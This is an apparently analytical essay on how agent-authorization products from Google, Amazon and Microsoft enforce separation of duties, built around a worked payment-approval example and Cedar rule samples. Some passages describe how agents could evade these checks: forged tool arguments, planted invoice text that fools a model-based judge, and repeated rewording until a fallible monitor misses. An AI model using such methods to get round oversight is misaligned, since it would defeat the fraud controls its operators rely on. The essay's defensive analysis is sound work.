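# How far products that authorize AI agents enforce separation of duties

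## What separation of duties requires a checkpoint to remember

Separation of duties (SoD) is the rule that different parties must carry out conflicting steps of the same business process. Its main purpose is to prevent fraud and serious error. In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) give the example of purchase orders. A person who both creates and approves orders can approve a phony one and pocket the money. If different people do the two jobs, they have to conspire to commit the fraud, and they are more likely to be exposed. Offices applied the rule to paper forms by requiring a signature for each step. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a similar rule, "separation of privilege", among eight design principles for computer security. They credited R. Needham with the remark that a mechanism with two keys is more robust than a mechanism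 with one.

AI agents can now carry out steps of this kind. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which outside functions to run, which can include creating a payment or approving an expense. Cloud platforms, identity vendors and gateway makers sell products that check what agents may do. Most of these products' rules depend on the current request or the access an agent holds. But a separation rule often depends on who carried out the earlier steps, and a checkpoint (the place where software allows or refuses an action) can use that information only if something has stored it.

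Suppose a company uses a payment system in which one party creates a payment and another must approve it before the money leaves. Payment P-17 is for 8,000 euros to a supplier. Alice, who works in accounts, runs two agents, A1 and A2, and her colleague Bob runs a third, B1. Each agent is a *principal*, an authenticated identity to which the system attributes requests. The company is short of staff and would like all three agents to be able to create and approve payments. The only restriction it wants is that nobody may approve a payment they created.

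### Static, dynamic, object-based and history-based rules

The bluntest way to protect P-17 is to let no party hold both permissions, which is called static SoD. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, made separation of duties one of its two main defences against commercial fraud and error. The other was to let users change data only through programs that keep it correct. For computer systems, the paper recommended permitting each user to run only certain sets of programs. The security administrator who granted these permissions had to keep conflicting duties apart by hand. Simon and Zurko remark that administrators rarely repeated this difficult job.

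The American standard for role-based access control, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), defines static SoD precisely. A role is a job function to which an administrator attaches permissions. A static constraint is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least two. No user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. In the standard's example, nobody at a company may hold three of the four purchasing roles. For payments, the pair would be ({creator, approver}, 2), so A1 could hold either role but not both.

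Static SoD needs only an assignment-time check, which software runs when somebody requests or grants access. This check takes little effort, but it doesn't suit the way real offices work. In 1990 Nash and Poland observed in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that purchasing officers routinely type in invoices when there is a backlog. A supervisor would seem "exceedingly unhelpful" if he refused to answer a customer's inquiry because company rules barred supervisors from clerical work. The check also misses conflicts between roles held at different times. Suppose A1 holds the creator role on Monday and creates P-17, and on Tuesday an administrator replaces that role with the approver role. Each assignment passes the check because A1 never held both roles at once, but A1 can now approve the payment it created.

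Dynamic SoD, as the ANSI standard defines it, lets a user hold both roles but not use them together. The limit applies to a session, a period of work for which the user switches on some of the roles he or she holds. Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, give a compact version of the formula. For every constraint (rs, n) and every session s,

|session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n.

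In words, fewer than n of the conflicting roles may be active in any one session. The standard's example is a shop where the same person may act as cashier and as cashier supervisor. To become supervisor, she must first drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the cash drawer. The rule works here because the risk comes from the open drawer, which is closed when she drops the role. P-17, however, still exists after A1 drops the creator role. A1 can create the payment, drop that role, activate the approver role and approve the payment, without ever having both roles active at once. Seven years before the standard appeared, Simon and Zurko had noticed that simple dynamic SoD does not stop a person from creating an order and approving the same order at a different time.

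The standard's wording may suggest more protection than its formula gives. The prose speaks of constraints on roles active "within or across a user's sessions", but the formula takes each session separately, so A1 could even keep two sessions open, one for each role. (INCITS's *Information technology* (2012) is a later edition of the standard, now marked as historical.)

Nash and Poland attached the rule to the record instead. Under their *object-based* SoD, a user may carry out a step on a record if the user has permission for that type of step and has carried out no other step on that record. In their example, an invoice must be entered, verified against the goods received, and authorized for payment. A purchasing officer may enter one invoice and verify another, but may not do both to the same invoice. A1 could therefore approve any payment in the queue except those it has already acted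 on in any session.

The object-based rule is slightly too strict. If A1 creates P-17 and then attaches the supplier's invoice to it, the attachment breaks the rule, although it gives nobody a chance to steal. Simon and Zurko proposed *history-based* SoD to allow such harmless repetition. Under their definition, a party may act on a record as often as it likes, provided that it does not perform all the steps of the task on that record. They built the rules from conditions on past actions. HasDone holds if a given party has carried out a given action on a given record, and NeverDid holds if the party has not. Under their rule for purchase orders, a member of the approvers' team may approve an order if another party, from the creators' team, HasDone the creation of that order. This single rule blocks both self-approval and approval of an order that no authorized creator made. Taken broadly,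 history-based SoD covers every rule that allows or blocks the current action based on which earlier actions were taken, by whom and on which record, and object-based SoD is a strict case of it.

The idea is older than the name. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, attached to each record an expression that constrains the steps people may take on it, and that turns into a history as they take them. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, works this through for a check. The expression starts as

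prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk

and after two steps it reads

prepare • Tom; approve • Dick; issue • clerk.

If Tom now tries to issue the check, the system refuses, because the three names must differ. Harry, another clerk, may issue it. Sandhu calls this "dynamic" separation of duties, meaning that the restriction follows the individual record. This is a much stronger requirement than the ANSI standard's limit on active roles. A product description that promises dynamic SoD could mean either requirement.

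Access to one record can also depend on which others a person has opened. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, published by Brewer and Nash in 1989, mathematically models the barrier that keeps a financial analyst from advising two competitors. A new analyst may open any oil company's files. Once she has opened Oil Company A's files, she can no longer open Oil Company B's, even though neither the files nor her rank has changed. She can still open a bank's files. The system needs a table of who has accessed what, initially all false, and must update it each time it grants access.

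### How a tool call is authorized

To act on a payment system, an agent's language model usually proposes a *tool call*, a request to run a named function in an outside system with given arguments. For P-17, the function might be `approve_payment` and the argument `payment_id = P-17`. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. A company can control these calls with a *gateway*, a proxy between the agent and its tools that can allow or refuse each call.

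The gateway usually hands the decision to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules. It first turns the tool call into a query with four parts:

- the principal, for example A1, with its roles;
- the action, here approving a payment;
- the resource, here P-17, or in some designs only the tool itself;
- the context, which holds whatever else the gateway supplies, such as the amount or the time of day.

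The engine compares the query with the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". After an "allow", the gateway passes the call to the payment system, and after a "deny", the agent gets an error. This is a run-time check because it happens just before the action.

The March 2026 blog post *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes the usual mapping for an office assistant that can approve expenses. The user is the subject, the tool is the resource, and the arguments form part of the context. A rule can then allow managers to approve expenses below 1,000 dollars. This control is useful and common, but it uses only information from the current request and the user's current role.

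According to the same post, most agents call tools with a service account or key that the developer set up, so the tool receives no information about who started the conversation. If Alice and Bob both work through one such agent, the payment system attributes everything they do to a single principal. A rule against self-approval would then block Bob from approving Alice's payment, even though that is the approval the company wants.

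The word "approval" could also cause confusion. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses it for a user's or reviewer's explicit confirmation that an agent may go ahead with a sensitive operation. Many agent products can pause and ask for one. But if A1 created P-17 and now asks Alice whether it may approve the payment, her click involves a human but not a second party, and she could be approving her own payment in two steps.

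### Two requests and one missing fact

Suppose that A1 created P-17 on Monday. On Tuesday both A1 and B1 ask to approve it.

| Part of the query | Request from the creator | Request from a stranger to P-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | A1, role "payments staff" | B1, role "payments staff" |
| Action | Approve payment | Approve payment |
| Resource | P-17 | P-17 |
| Context | 8,000 euros, Tuesday, 10:30 | 8,000 euros, Tuesday, 10:30 |

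The requests are identical except for the agent's name, and nothing in the query connects either name with the creation of P-17. The company wants to refuse A1 and permit B1, but a general rule about payments staff gives the same answer for both.

A rule that mentions the differing names would not help, because the right answer can change with the history even when the request stays the same. Let q be A1's request, with all four parts fixed. The right answer to q is "deny" if A1 created P-17 and "allow" if B1 did. An engine that works only from the query and a fixed set of rules computes some function f(q), so it returns the same value in both cases and is wrong in one of them. A richer rule language would not fix this, because the engine would still lack who created P-17 as an input.

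Brewer and Nash made a similar argument against the Bell–LaPadula model, the standard military scheme of the time, which decides access from labels on users and files. Suppose one analyst falls ill and management wants a second analyst to take over one of her companies. An administrator could change the second analyst's label, but only after checking that he has not read a competitor's files, which the labels do not record. Another approach, the access matrix, lists each party's rights over each object. Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, found that even a recent and more expressive matrix model needed an extension to handle Sandhu's expressions satisfactorily.

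There are three obvious ways to supply the missing fact. Somebody can add a rule after each creation ("A1 may not approve P-17"), which stores the history in the policy. The payment system can keep a `created_by` field, which the gateway reads and places in the query, so the engine only has to compare two names. Or the gateway can keep its own log of earlier calls and let the rules refer to it. Any of these can work, but in the `created_by` design the value has to come from the payment system. If the agent fills it in as an argument of the tool call, a mistaken or manipulated agent can write any name there. Sandhu made the general point in 1990 that the system must record user identities "with guaranteed correctness", a facility he found lacking in the commercial access-control systems of his day.

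### What has to be stored

The minimum a checkpoint must remember depends on the kind of rule. The entries below follow from the definitions, assuming that a payment closes once the company has paid or cancelled it.

| Rule | Stored facts | How long | Shared across sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static SoD | Roles or permissions each principal holds | As long as the principal holds them | Yes, but they say nothing about past actions |
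| Dynamic SoD (ANSI) | Roles now active in each session | Until the role is dropped or the session ends | No |
| Object-based SoD | Who has acted on each record | Until the record closes | Yes, all sessions that can reach the record |
| History-based SoD | Who took which action on each record | Until no later step depends on it | Yes, all sessions that can reach the record |

Simon and Zurko picture the last of these as a three-dimensional table with a yes-or-no cell for each combination of principal, action and target. The cells don't need timestamps, even for rules about order. Approval can't come before creation, for example, because it is allowed only if the "created" cell is already yes.

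A table with a cell for every combination of agent, action and payment would be mostly empty. With 200 agents, three actions and 10,000 payments, it would have six million cells. Nash and Poland suggested instead giving each record a label with one slot for each type of step, and storing in that slot the identity of whoever carried out the step. The same 10,000 payments then need only 30,000 slots. A slot with no identity in it is marked either "not permitted" or "not yet executed". When a user requests a step, the system checks whether the user may perform that type of step at all, whether the record allows it, and whether the user's identity already appears in another slot.

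According to Sandhu, how long the checkpoint must keep the facts depends on the life of the record. A voucher or a payment goes through perhaps a dozen steps at most before it is archived, so the system can keep its full history while it is live. An account may stay open for decades and collect thousands of debits, and keeping all of them at the checkpoint would be impractical and unnecessary. For accounts, Sandhu keeps only the steps that happen once, such as who opened the account, and lets users change an account only as a side effect of a step on some short-lived record. He wants the opening remembered because a supervisor who created an account should not approve checks drawn on it. In the payment example, if A1 registered the supplier last year, the company may want somebody else to approve P-17, and a log that goes back only one month could not support that rule.

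If the gateway keeps a separate history for each session, the form of the rule determines how it fails. Suppose A1 creates a payment and then opens a new session, where the history is empty. A rule in NeverDid form ("allow approval if this principal never created this payment") lets A1 approve the payment. A rule in HasDone form ("allow approval if a different principal has created this payment") refuses both A1 and B1. The NeverDid failure is worse for a control against fraud because it is silent, whereas the HasDone failure is a nuisance that people will notice within a day.

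Gateways face practical problems that a database with built-in labels does not. When A1 calls `create_payment`, the number P-17 may not exist yet, because the payment system assigns it and returns it in the response. A gateway that logs only requests then has no record of which payment A1 created, so it cannot match that entry to the later approval. A permitted call can also fail. Nash and Poland fill a slot only after the step succeeds. If the gateway logs an attempted approval that the payment system then rejected, a rule that requires prior approval may release money based on an approval that never took effect. The log also covers only what passes through the gateway. Zhou and Zhang say that the research systems that check relationships between calls enforce such dependencies "when the monitor observes them". If A1 can create P-17 through a web page or a second gateway, the first gateway's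 log will not show that A1 created it.

A checkpoint also has to record which person each agent is acting for. For simplicity, the ANSI standard defines a user as a human being, though it says the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Brewer and Nash are stricter. They warn against treating each combination of a user and a program as a separate subject, since anyone could then reach two competing companies' files by opening them with different programs. The same problem arises with agents. If Alice has A1 create P-17 and A2 approve it, a history that lists only agents contains two different names, and P-17 is approved even though Alice directed both steps.

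Simon and Zurko dealt with this by grouping all of a person's principals under an "actor" and applying the separation rules to actors. They acknowledged that software alone cannot establish that a group is complete, so administrators have to ensure this by other means. For agents, the store needs a reliable link from each agent to the person or team behind it, and a new agent must get that link before it can act.

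Even a correct link may not be enough to show that two agents are independent. Sandhu considered a process in which programs make the decisions, and argued that the separation should then apply to the people who write, maintain and install the programs, so that no one programmer can modify the prepare, approve and issue steps. On that view, A1 and B1 are not separate parties if one engineer can rewrite the instructions of both, whoever runs them. Few payment histories will record who can rewrite an agent's instructions.

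Finally, a usable history needs a way to make corrections. Nash and Poland, like Sandhu, discuss a supervisor who fills in for an absent clerk and then finds that he is the only person left who can approve. They let another authorized person take over responsibility for the earlier step. The new name goes into the slot, and the old one moves to the audit trail. Without this option, Nash and Poland expect people to borrow each other's passwords. But anyone who can edit the slots can defeat the rule, so an agent bound by the history should not be able to rewrite it alone.

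### Four tests and three grades

These requirements lead to four tests for any product that authorizes agents. In each test, A1 has permission both to create and to approve payments. Otherwise, a static rule that refused A1 every approval would pass most of the tests.

1. *Same session.* A1 creates P-17 and asks to approve it before the session ends. The product should refuse.
2. *Later session.* A1 creates P-17, the session ends, and A1 asks to approve the payment in a new one. The product should refuse.
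3. *Two agents of one person.* A1 creates P-17 and A2 asks to approve it. Alice runs both. The product should refuse A2 and allow Bob's agent B1.
4. *Prior approval.* A1 asks to release the money for P-17 under a rule that requires an earlier approval by a different party. The product should refuse while there is no approval, or only A1's own, and agree once B1 has approved.

A1 must also remain able to approve P-18, which B1 created. A product that refuses this has fallen back on static SoD.

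ANSI-style dynamic SoD does not dependably pass any of the four tests, since A1 can drop one role and pick up the other even within a session. A per-session history is enough for the same-session test. The later-session test needs a store that outlives the session, and the two-agents test needs both that store and a link from agents to people. The prior-approval test differs from these because it checks whether the rule language can require a past event as well as forbid one. Requiring approvals from two separate groups can meet this test and protect a payment even when nobody knows who created it. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, with several thousand units in use, that authenticated payment instructions only after one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had authorized them. The teams had no members in common. The clerks who typed in the instructions never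 logged in, because responsibility lay with the officers.

Each product receives one of three grades on each test. *Enforced* means that the vendor documents a working mechanism, including where the history comes from and what conditions a rule can place on it. *Buildable* means that the product offers a hook, such as a context field or a custom function that runs before each call, but the customer must keep the history and supply it. A customer who builds the store well may end up with a good control, but the customer's own software keeps the record of who created P-17. *Claimed* means that the vendor asserts the result but documents no mechanism.

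One product can earn different grades on different tests. A grade also holds only for the month in which someone read the documentation, since vendors revise it often. If the documentation does not mention a capability, none of the grades applies, because the feature may be either absent or undocumented.

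## What cloud platforms' rules can refer to: Google, Amazon and Microsoft

To stop A1 from approving P-17, a rule must be able to refer to who created the payment. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell hosted checkpoints for agents, and Google and Amazon (whose cloud division is AWS) also document which facts a rule may use. Customers can combine those facts in any way the rule language allows, but they cannot add facts that the platform does not supply. Comparing the documented facts with the payment example therefore largely shows whether a rule could block A1's approval.

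### Google's access policies

Google's checkpoint is Agent Gateway, a proxy for traffic between agents and the users, tools and other agents they deal with. It became generally available on June 18, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). When an agent sends a request out, the gateway consults Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), a Google service that checks whether an identity may reach a resource. IAP applies the customer's Access policies, which belong to Google's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM). Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* described the check as follows in September 2026:

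1. The agent connects with its own certificate, which tells IAP that the caller is A1.
2. IAP looks for rules that name A1 or a set of agents that includes A1.
3. Each rule has an effect, "allow" or "deny", and may have a condition. The effect applies only if the whole condition is true.
4. A "deny" overrides an "allow".

If no rule allows a connection, the gateway blocks it, as Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* explains. Administrators can start in dry-run mode, which logs what the gateway would have blocked but lets the traffic through.

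The conditions decide how much a rule can express. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies*, read in October 2026, lists everything they can refer to. (CEL is the small expression language in which customers write them.)

| Destination of the request | Facts a condition can use |
|---|---|
| Anything in the customer's Agent Registry, a catalogue of approved destinations | Whether the catalogue lists it; its type, location and project |
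| Registered agent or endpoint | Its name |
| Registered MCP server | Names of the server, method, tool, prompt and resource; four hints about the tool: read-only, destructive, idempotent, open-world |
| Unregistered destination | Host, path and HTTP method |

Every fact in the list describes where the request is going. None describes an earlier action or gives the value of a tool's argument. The September list was the same. A rule can therefore apply specifically to `approve_payment`, but its result cannot differ between P-17 and P-18, or between 8,000 euros and 8 euros.

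The arguments are probably missing because of the order in which the gateway works. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* states that the type of policy used for IAP evaluates HTTP headers "before any application payload is processed". An MCP call carries its arguments in the payload.

If the payment system were an unregistered web service with addresses such as `/payments/P-17/approve`, a condition could partly get round this limit by matching the path to identify the payment. But somebody would still have to write a new rule after A1 created the payment.

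The hints also deserve some caution. An idempotent tool, for example, leaves the same result whether it runs once or twice with the same arguments. According to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, the gateway's idempotent and open-world values are declared in a file in the Agent Registry. The gateway does not determine them by observing calls. If the read-only hint is declared the same way, mistakenly marking `approve_payment` as read-only would let it through every rule that allows read-only tools.

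Access policies are good at static splits. The company could allow A1 to use `create_payment` and add a deny rule for A1 with this condition:

```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.name == 'approve_payment'
```

Deny rules override allow rules, so the split would hold even if a later rule mistakenly allowed A1 every payment tool. But an administrator has to remember to write the deny rule. Google's overview doesn't describe a constraint like ANSI's ({creator, approver}, 2), which would reject any assignment that gave one agent both roles.

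Google has a separate control for its own MCP servers, described in Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*. Customers can restrict calls by service, tool name, read-only status or the ID of the client application. The control does not cover servers outside Google Cloud, so it would not help with an outside payment system.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's second layer does look at the conversation. Under a semantic governance policy, an administrator writes a rule in ordinary English, and a language model applies it to the tool calls that an agent's own model proposes. Google released these policies in public preview on June 29, 2026. The commands in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* were still in beta in November.

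Google says in its governance guide that the policies prevent agents from "running unsafe combinations of tools". Creating and approving the same payment would be a natural example.

When the agent's model proposes a call, such as "run `approve_payment` on P-17", the gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent. The gateway uses the agent's identity to look up its constraints, then sends them to the policy engine with the proposed call and the chat history. The engine's model checks whether the call obeys the constraints and, unless the customer has turned this check off, whether it fits what the user asked for. The engine returns ALLOW or DENY with a written rationale. After a DENY, it replaces the proposed call with a denial message, so the agent has no call to run.

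In its November 2026 overview, Google Cloud lists five inputs to the verdict:

- the user's current prompt;
- the constraints;
- the list of available tools;
- the chat history, covering current and past turns of the conversation;
- the proposed tool calls.

The chat history should normally include earlier calls, because an agent sends each tool's result back to its model before the next step. If A1 created P-17 earlier in the same conversation, the history the judging model receives should include both the call and the payment number it returned. One of Google's sample constraints depends on this history: "Allow shipping requests only for addresses that have been previously validated." Another Google example is verifying approvals before an agent submits an invoice.

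The overview does not mention other sessions. Since November 10, 2026, one policy engine has been able to govern agents in several of a customer's projects. The release notes describe this as sharing policies and agent identities, and they do not mention sharing chat histories.

The list of inputs to the judging model also leaves out the identity of the agent and of the person it works for, although the gateway uses the agent's identity to choose the constraints. An administrator could work around this by writing "this agent is A1, and it works for Alice" into A1's constraints.

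A chat history is also weaker evidence than a payment log, and it falls short of the reliable record of identities that Sandhu asked for. The agent's software assembles the history and may shorten it in a long conversation. The history can also include text from outsiders, so an invoice with the line "Bob has already approved this payment" would appear alongside genuine results from the payment system. Google presents the policies partly as a defence against planted text, and a good model may well recognise that the line was planted.

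Google's setup sends only traffic to and from language models through this check, so the engine can't evaluate an action that no model proposed, such as an `approve_payment` call that a programmer has written an agent to always run at five o'clock. The engine also does not support streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece. If a streamed call returns "no verdict or an error", Google's troubleshooting guidance recommends turning streaming off.

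### Whether a model's verdict counts as enforcement

A rule judged by a language model arguably counts as enforcement. The policy engine sits outside the agent, and the agent's model cannot override a DENY. Google's sample configuration sets `failOpen` to false, so an engine failure should block traffic. A language model can also apply rules that can't be reduced to a list of fields, such as one against refunds that don't match the customer's complaint. Its judgment is fallible, but auditors accept sign-off by human supervisors as a control even though supervisors sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

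AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the opposite case, arguing that natural language is too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure. It adds that language models do not robustly tell commands from data, so an attacker can slip instructions into a tool's response. AWS sells a rival product, and its argument is mostly about the model that drives the agent. A second model used only for checking may do better, but it reads much of the same text, so whatever misleads the first model could also mislead the second.

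Google's advice gives this objection some support. In its guidance on writing constraints, Google Cloud warns against weak phrasing such as "Try to avoid...", because phrasing affects the model's judgments. It is much harder for an auditor to check that a company's rule against self-approval is phrased strongly enough than to check that the rule exists.

In practice, Google's and Amazon's positions are closer than the blog post suggests. Google describes semantic policies as adding to IAM rather than replacing it. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, Amazon lets a rule use a score for content safety or for signs of a prompt attack. That score is one input to a fixed rule, whereas in Google's design the model determines whether the rule applies.

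Google's overview and setup guide don't give the engine's error rates, which would help settle the matter. Customers can see how many calls the engine allowed and denied, how long each verdict took and how many tokens it used. To learn how many verdicts were wrong, they have to check them on cases where they know the right answer.

A company could do this in dry-run mode. If it submitted 300 varied self-approvals and the engine marked every one DENY, the company could be about 95% confident that the miss rate on cases like these is below 1%, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That might be good enough for honest mistakes by agents, but it's less reassuring against somebody who can reword the request and try again. With a 1% miss rate and independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

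The objection seems stronger for separation of duties. The payment system normally records exactly who created P-17, and comparing two names takes no judgment, so a model adds a source of error without adding anything the company needs. Google documents how a verdict takes effect, but it does not define a condition on past actions that always gives the same result. Semantic policies therefore receive the grade *claimed* where Google says they can do something close to the test.

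### Google's hook for a customer's own check

A company that wants an exact comparison on Google's gateway can write its own. The gateway can pass requests to a "custom authorization engine", a server that the company runs. In the version of this hook that inspects content, the server receives complete HTTP requests and responses and can block traffic.

The customer's server receives responses, so it can read the number the payment system assigns to a new payment, store "P-17, created by A1", and look up that record when a request to approve P-17 arrives. The customer has to supply the database, the comparison between creator and approver, and the link from A1 to Alice.

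According to Google's November 2026 instructions, the hook works on gateways for outgoing traffic, which accept up to four authorization policies in all. The sample settings give the server one second to reply. Google warns that the gateway does not validate the server's certificate, and tells customers to keep the server inside their private network. Anyone who could impersonate the server could also approve the payments.

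### Amazon's ordinary Cedar rules

Amazon's equivalent is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, announced as generally available on March 3 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It checks the calls agents make to their tools through AgentCore Gateway. Customers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed.

AWS's *Schema constraints*, read in August 2026, sets out what a Cedar rule can refer to. The action is the tool. The resource is always the gateway, so P-17 can only be an argument, under `context.input`, where a rule can read it along with the amount. The principal depends on how the caller logs in. If the caller presents an OAuth token (a signed digital pass), a rule can read "tags" taken from the token, such as a username or role. If the caller logs in through Amazon's own permission system, a rule can only match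 patterns in an identifier.

The same reference says that `context.input` is the only context available for such rules, apart from a special case for guardrails. But the October version of the authoring guide also documents `context.system.now`, the current time. So ordinary Cedar rules can depend on identity, tool, arguments and time.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* illustrates this with a refund tool that only John may use, and only for small amounts:

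```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Here `<gateway-arn>` stands for the full identifier of the gateway. Cedar decides each request in a fixed way:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches, the answer is DENY.
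2. Otherwise, if at least one `permit` rule matches, the answer is ALLOW.
3. If nothing matches, the answer is DENY.

John's request to refund 300 dollars is allowed because it matches the rule. Mary's request for the same amount and John's request for 700 dollars are denied because no rule permits them. If the company adds a `forbid` rule for orders more than 90 days old, as AWS does in its blog post, John's 300-dollar refund on a 120-day-old order matches both rules and is denied, because `forbid` overrides `permit`.

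The example also contains a small error. Its stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule uses `< 500`, so John cannot refund exactly $500. AWS offers an analysis tool that translates Cedar rules into formulas and finds, for instance, rules that can never apply. The tool can prove many properties of the rules as written, but it can't determine from the rules alone which limit the company wanted.

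A more serious limit is that the rule applies to each call separately. John can make ten refunds of $499, and each one passes. AWS describes standard Cedar policies as "stateless", meaning they consider only the current request.

An AWS blog post presents it as a strength that Cedar gives the same decision for identical requests "regardless of evaluation order or system state". This makes decisions predictable and easy to analyse, but it also rules out separation of duties by record, since identical requests to approve P-17 get the same answer whoever created it. AWS has since extended Cedar into a language called Dogwood, whose temporal policies can depend on earlier calls in a session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported its release in August.

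Ordinary Cedar can easily express a static split of duties. One `permit` rule can allow `create_payment` for callers whose token has the role "creator", and another can allow `approve_payment` for callers with the role "approver". The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny to the caller, so an agent in the creator role would not see `approve_payment` in its tool list. As with any static rule, a caller whose role changes between the two steps can create and approve the same payment.

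### Supplying the missing history to Cedar

Cedar can compare payment numbers, so a company can supply the history from outside. AWS's documentation for ordinary Cedar does not describe this use, but the features it does describe seem sufficient.

One way is to write the history into the policy. After A1 creates P-17, the company's own software would add this rule:

```
forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
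  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___approve_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  context.input.payment_id == "P-17" &&
  principal.hasTag("owner") &&
  principal.getTag("owner") == "alice"
};
```

The "owner" tag would come from the token and name the person behind each agent, so the rule would block both A1 and A2, while a broader `permit` rule would allow B1. A1 could still act on P-18, which Bob's agent created.

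This works in theory but is clumsy, because a company with 10,000 live payments would need 10,000 such rules. A1 could also approve the payment after creating it but before the new rule takes effect. An agent whose token lacked the "owner" tag would escape the rule unless the `permit` rule also required the tag.

A tidier way is to put the decision in the token. Before an agent approves a payment, it would ask a service that the company runs. The service would look up who created P-17 and, if the creator was somebody else's agent, issue a short-lived token with the tag `may_approve` set to "P-17". A single Cedar rule could then serve every payment:

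```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___approve_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("may_approve") &&
  principal.getTag("may_approve") == context.input.payment_id
};
```

If the service fails, nobody gets a token and nobody can approve, so the failure is visible. This assumes that no other rule permits approvals.

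The design also keeps the important fact in the token. AWS points out in its blog post that a language model cannot invent or alter a value in the token, whereas the model does supply the tool's arguments. Here A1 supplies only the payment number. If it writes P-18 to get past the check, it is asking to approve P-18, and its token doesn't match that payment.

However, the company's own service, which runs outside Amazon's product, decides whether A1 and the creator are separate parties. Cedar only checks that the token fits the request.

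### Microsoft's hosted controls

Microsoft bases its controls on the agent's identity. In November 2025 it announced an expanded public preview of Entra Agent ID, which registers agents and gives each new one an identity. Microsoft said it protects agents' access to resources with identity protection, Conditional Access and network controls, which together are meant to block risky agents and keep agents away from malicious destinations. The network controls include filtering by web address and restricting file uploads and downloads.

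Conditional Access is Microsoft's system of access policies for its identity service. According to the announcement, web filtering policies can use device, user, risk and location as context through Conditional Access. These facts describe the caller and its circumstances. The announcement does not mention a tool's arguments, the record a call affects or what an agent did earlier.

The same announcement introduced Agent 365, a "control plane" for managing a company's agents from Microsoft and other vendors. It uses Entra to control access, Microsoft Purview to protect the data that agents use and create, and Microsoft Defender to guard agents against threats. Administrators see all of this in one place. The announcement doesn't describe a rule in Agent 365 that compares two actions on the same payment, or run-time checks in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents.

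Microsoft's announcement is much weaker evidence of what rules can refer to than Google's published schema. Google lists the attributes a condition can contain, so a fact's absence from the list suggests that conditions can't refer to it. A launch post covers whatever the company wants to promote, and Microsoft may well document finer checks in its reference material. The announcement's omission of a check therefore doesn't show that these controls lack it.

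It does suggest one static split, in which the company could run payment entry and payment approval as separate resources and give A1 access only to the first. The announcement doesn't address whether Conditional Access could separate two tools inside a single payment system. Microsoft's access packages, which grant access for a limited time, also deal with the access an agent holds rather than what it has done.

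### The four tests

A1 may both create and approve payments in all four tests, so none of the static splits above can pass them. In the table, "Silent" means the documentation does not mention the capability, and "Not expressible" means the rule cannot be written for an MCP tool using the documented conditions.

| Mechanism and date of reading | Same session | Later session | Two agents of one person | Prior approval |
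|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google access policies, October 2026 | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| Google semantic governance policies, November 2026 | Claimed | Silent | Silent | Claimed |
| Google custom authorization engine, November 2026 | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable |
| Amazon ordinary Cedar rules, April to October 2026 | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable |
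| Microsoft hosted controls, November 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Semantic policies are the hardest of these to grade. In the same-session test, the judging model probably has the evidence it needs. In a new session, the chat history no longer shows that A1 created P-17. The wording of the constraint then matters in the same way as the choice between NeverDid and HasDone. "Do not approve a payment this agent created" would probably let A1 approve P-17, while "Approve only payments that another agent has created" may block B1 as well as A1.

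A customer could improve on this by requiring the agent to look up the payment first, which would put the creator's name in the chat history for the model to read. This would help with later sessions, and with A2 if the lookup also returned the name of the creator's owner. It could also cover prior approval if the payment system returned the approver's name. But the company would then have a reliable record of who did what, and a few lines of code in a custom authorization engine could compare the names exactly.

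## How Amazon's temporal policies use an agent's session history

Ordinary Cedar rules depend only on the current request. In August 2026, Amazon added *temporal policies* to AgentCore, rules that can also depend on earlier tool calls in the same session. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that these policies are needed because an agent chooses its tools, their arguments and their order as it goes along, whereas older software fixed the order of steps in code. A call that is harmless by itself may do damage after certain other calls.

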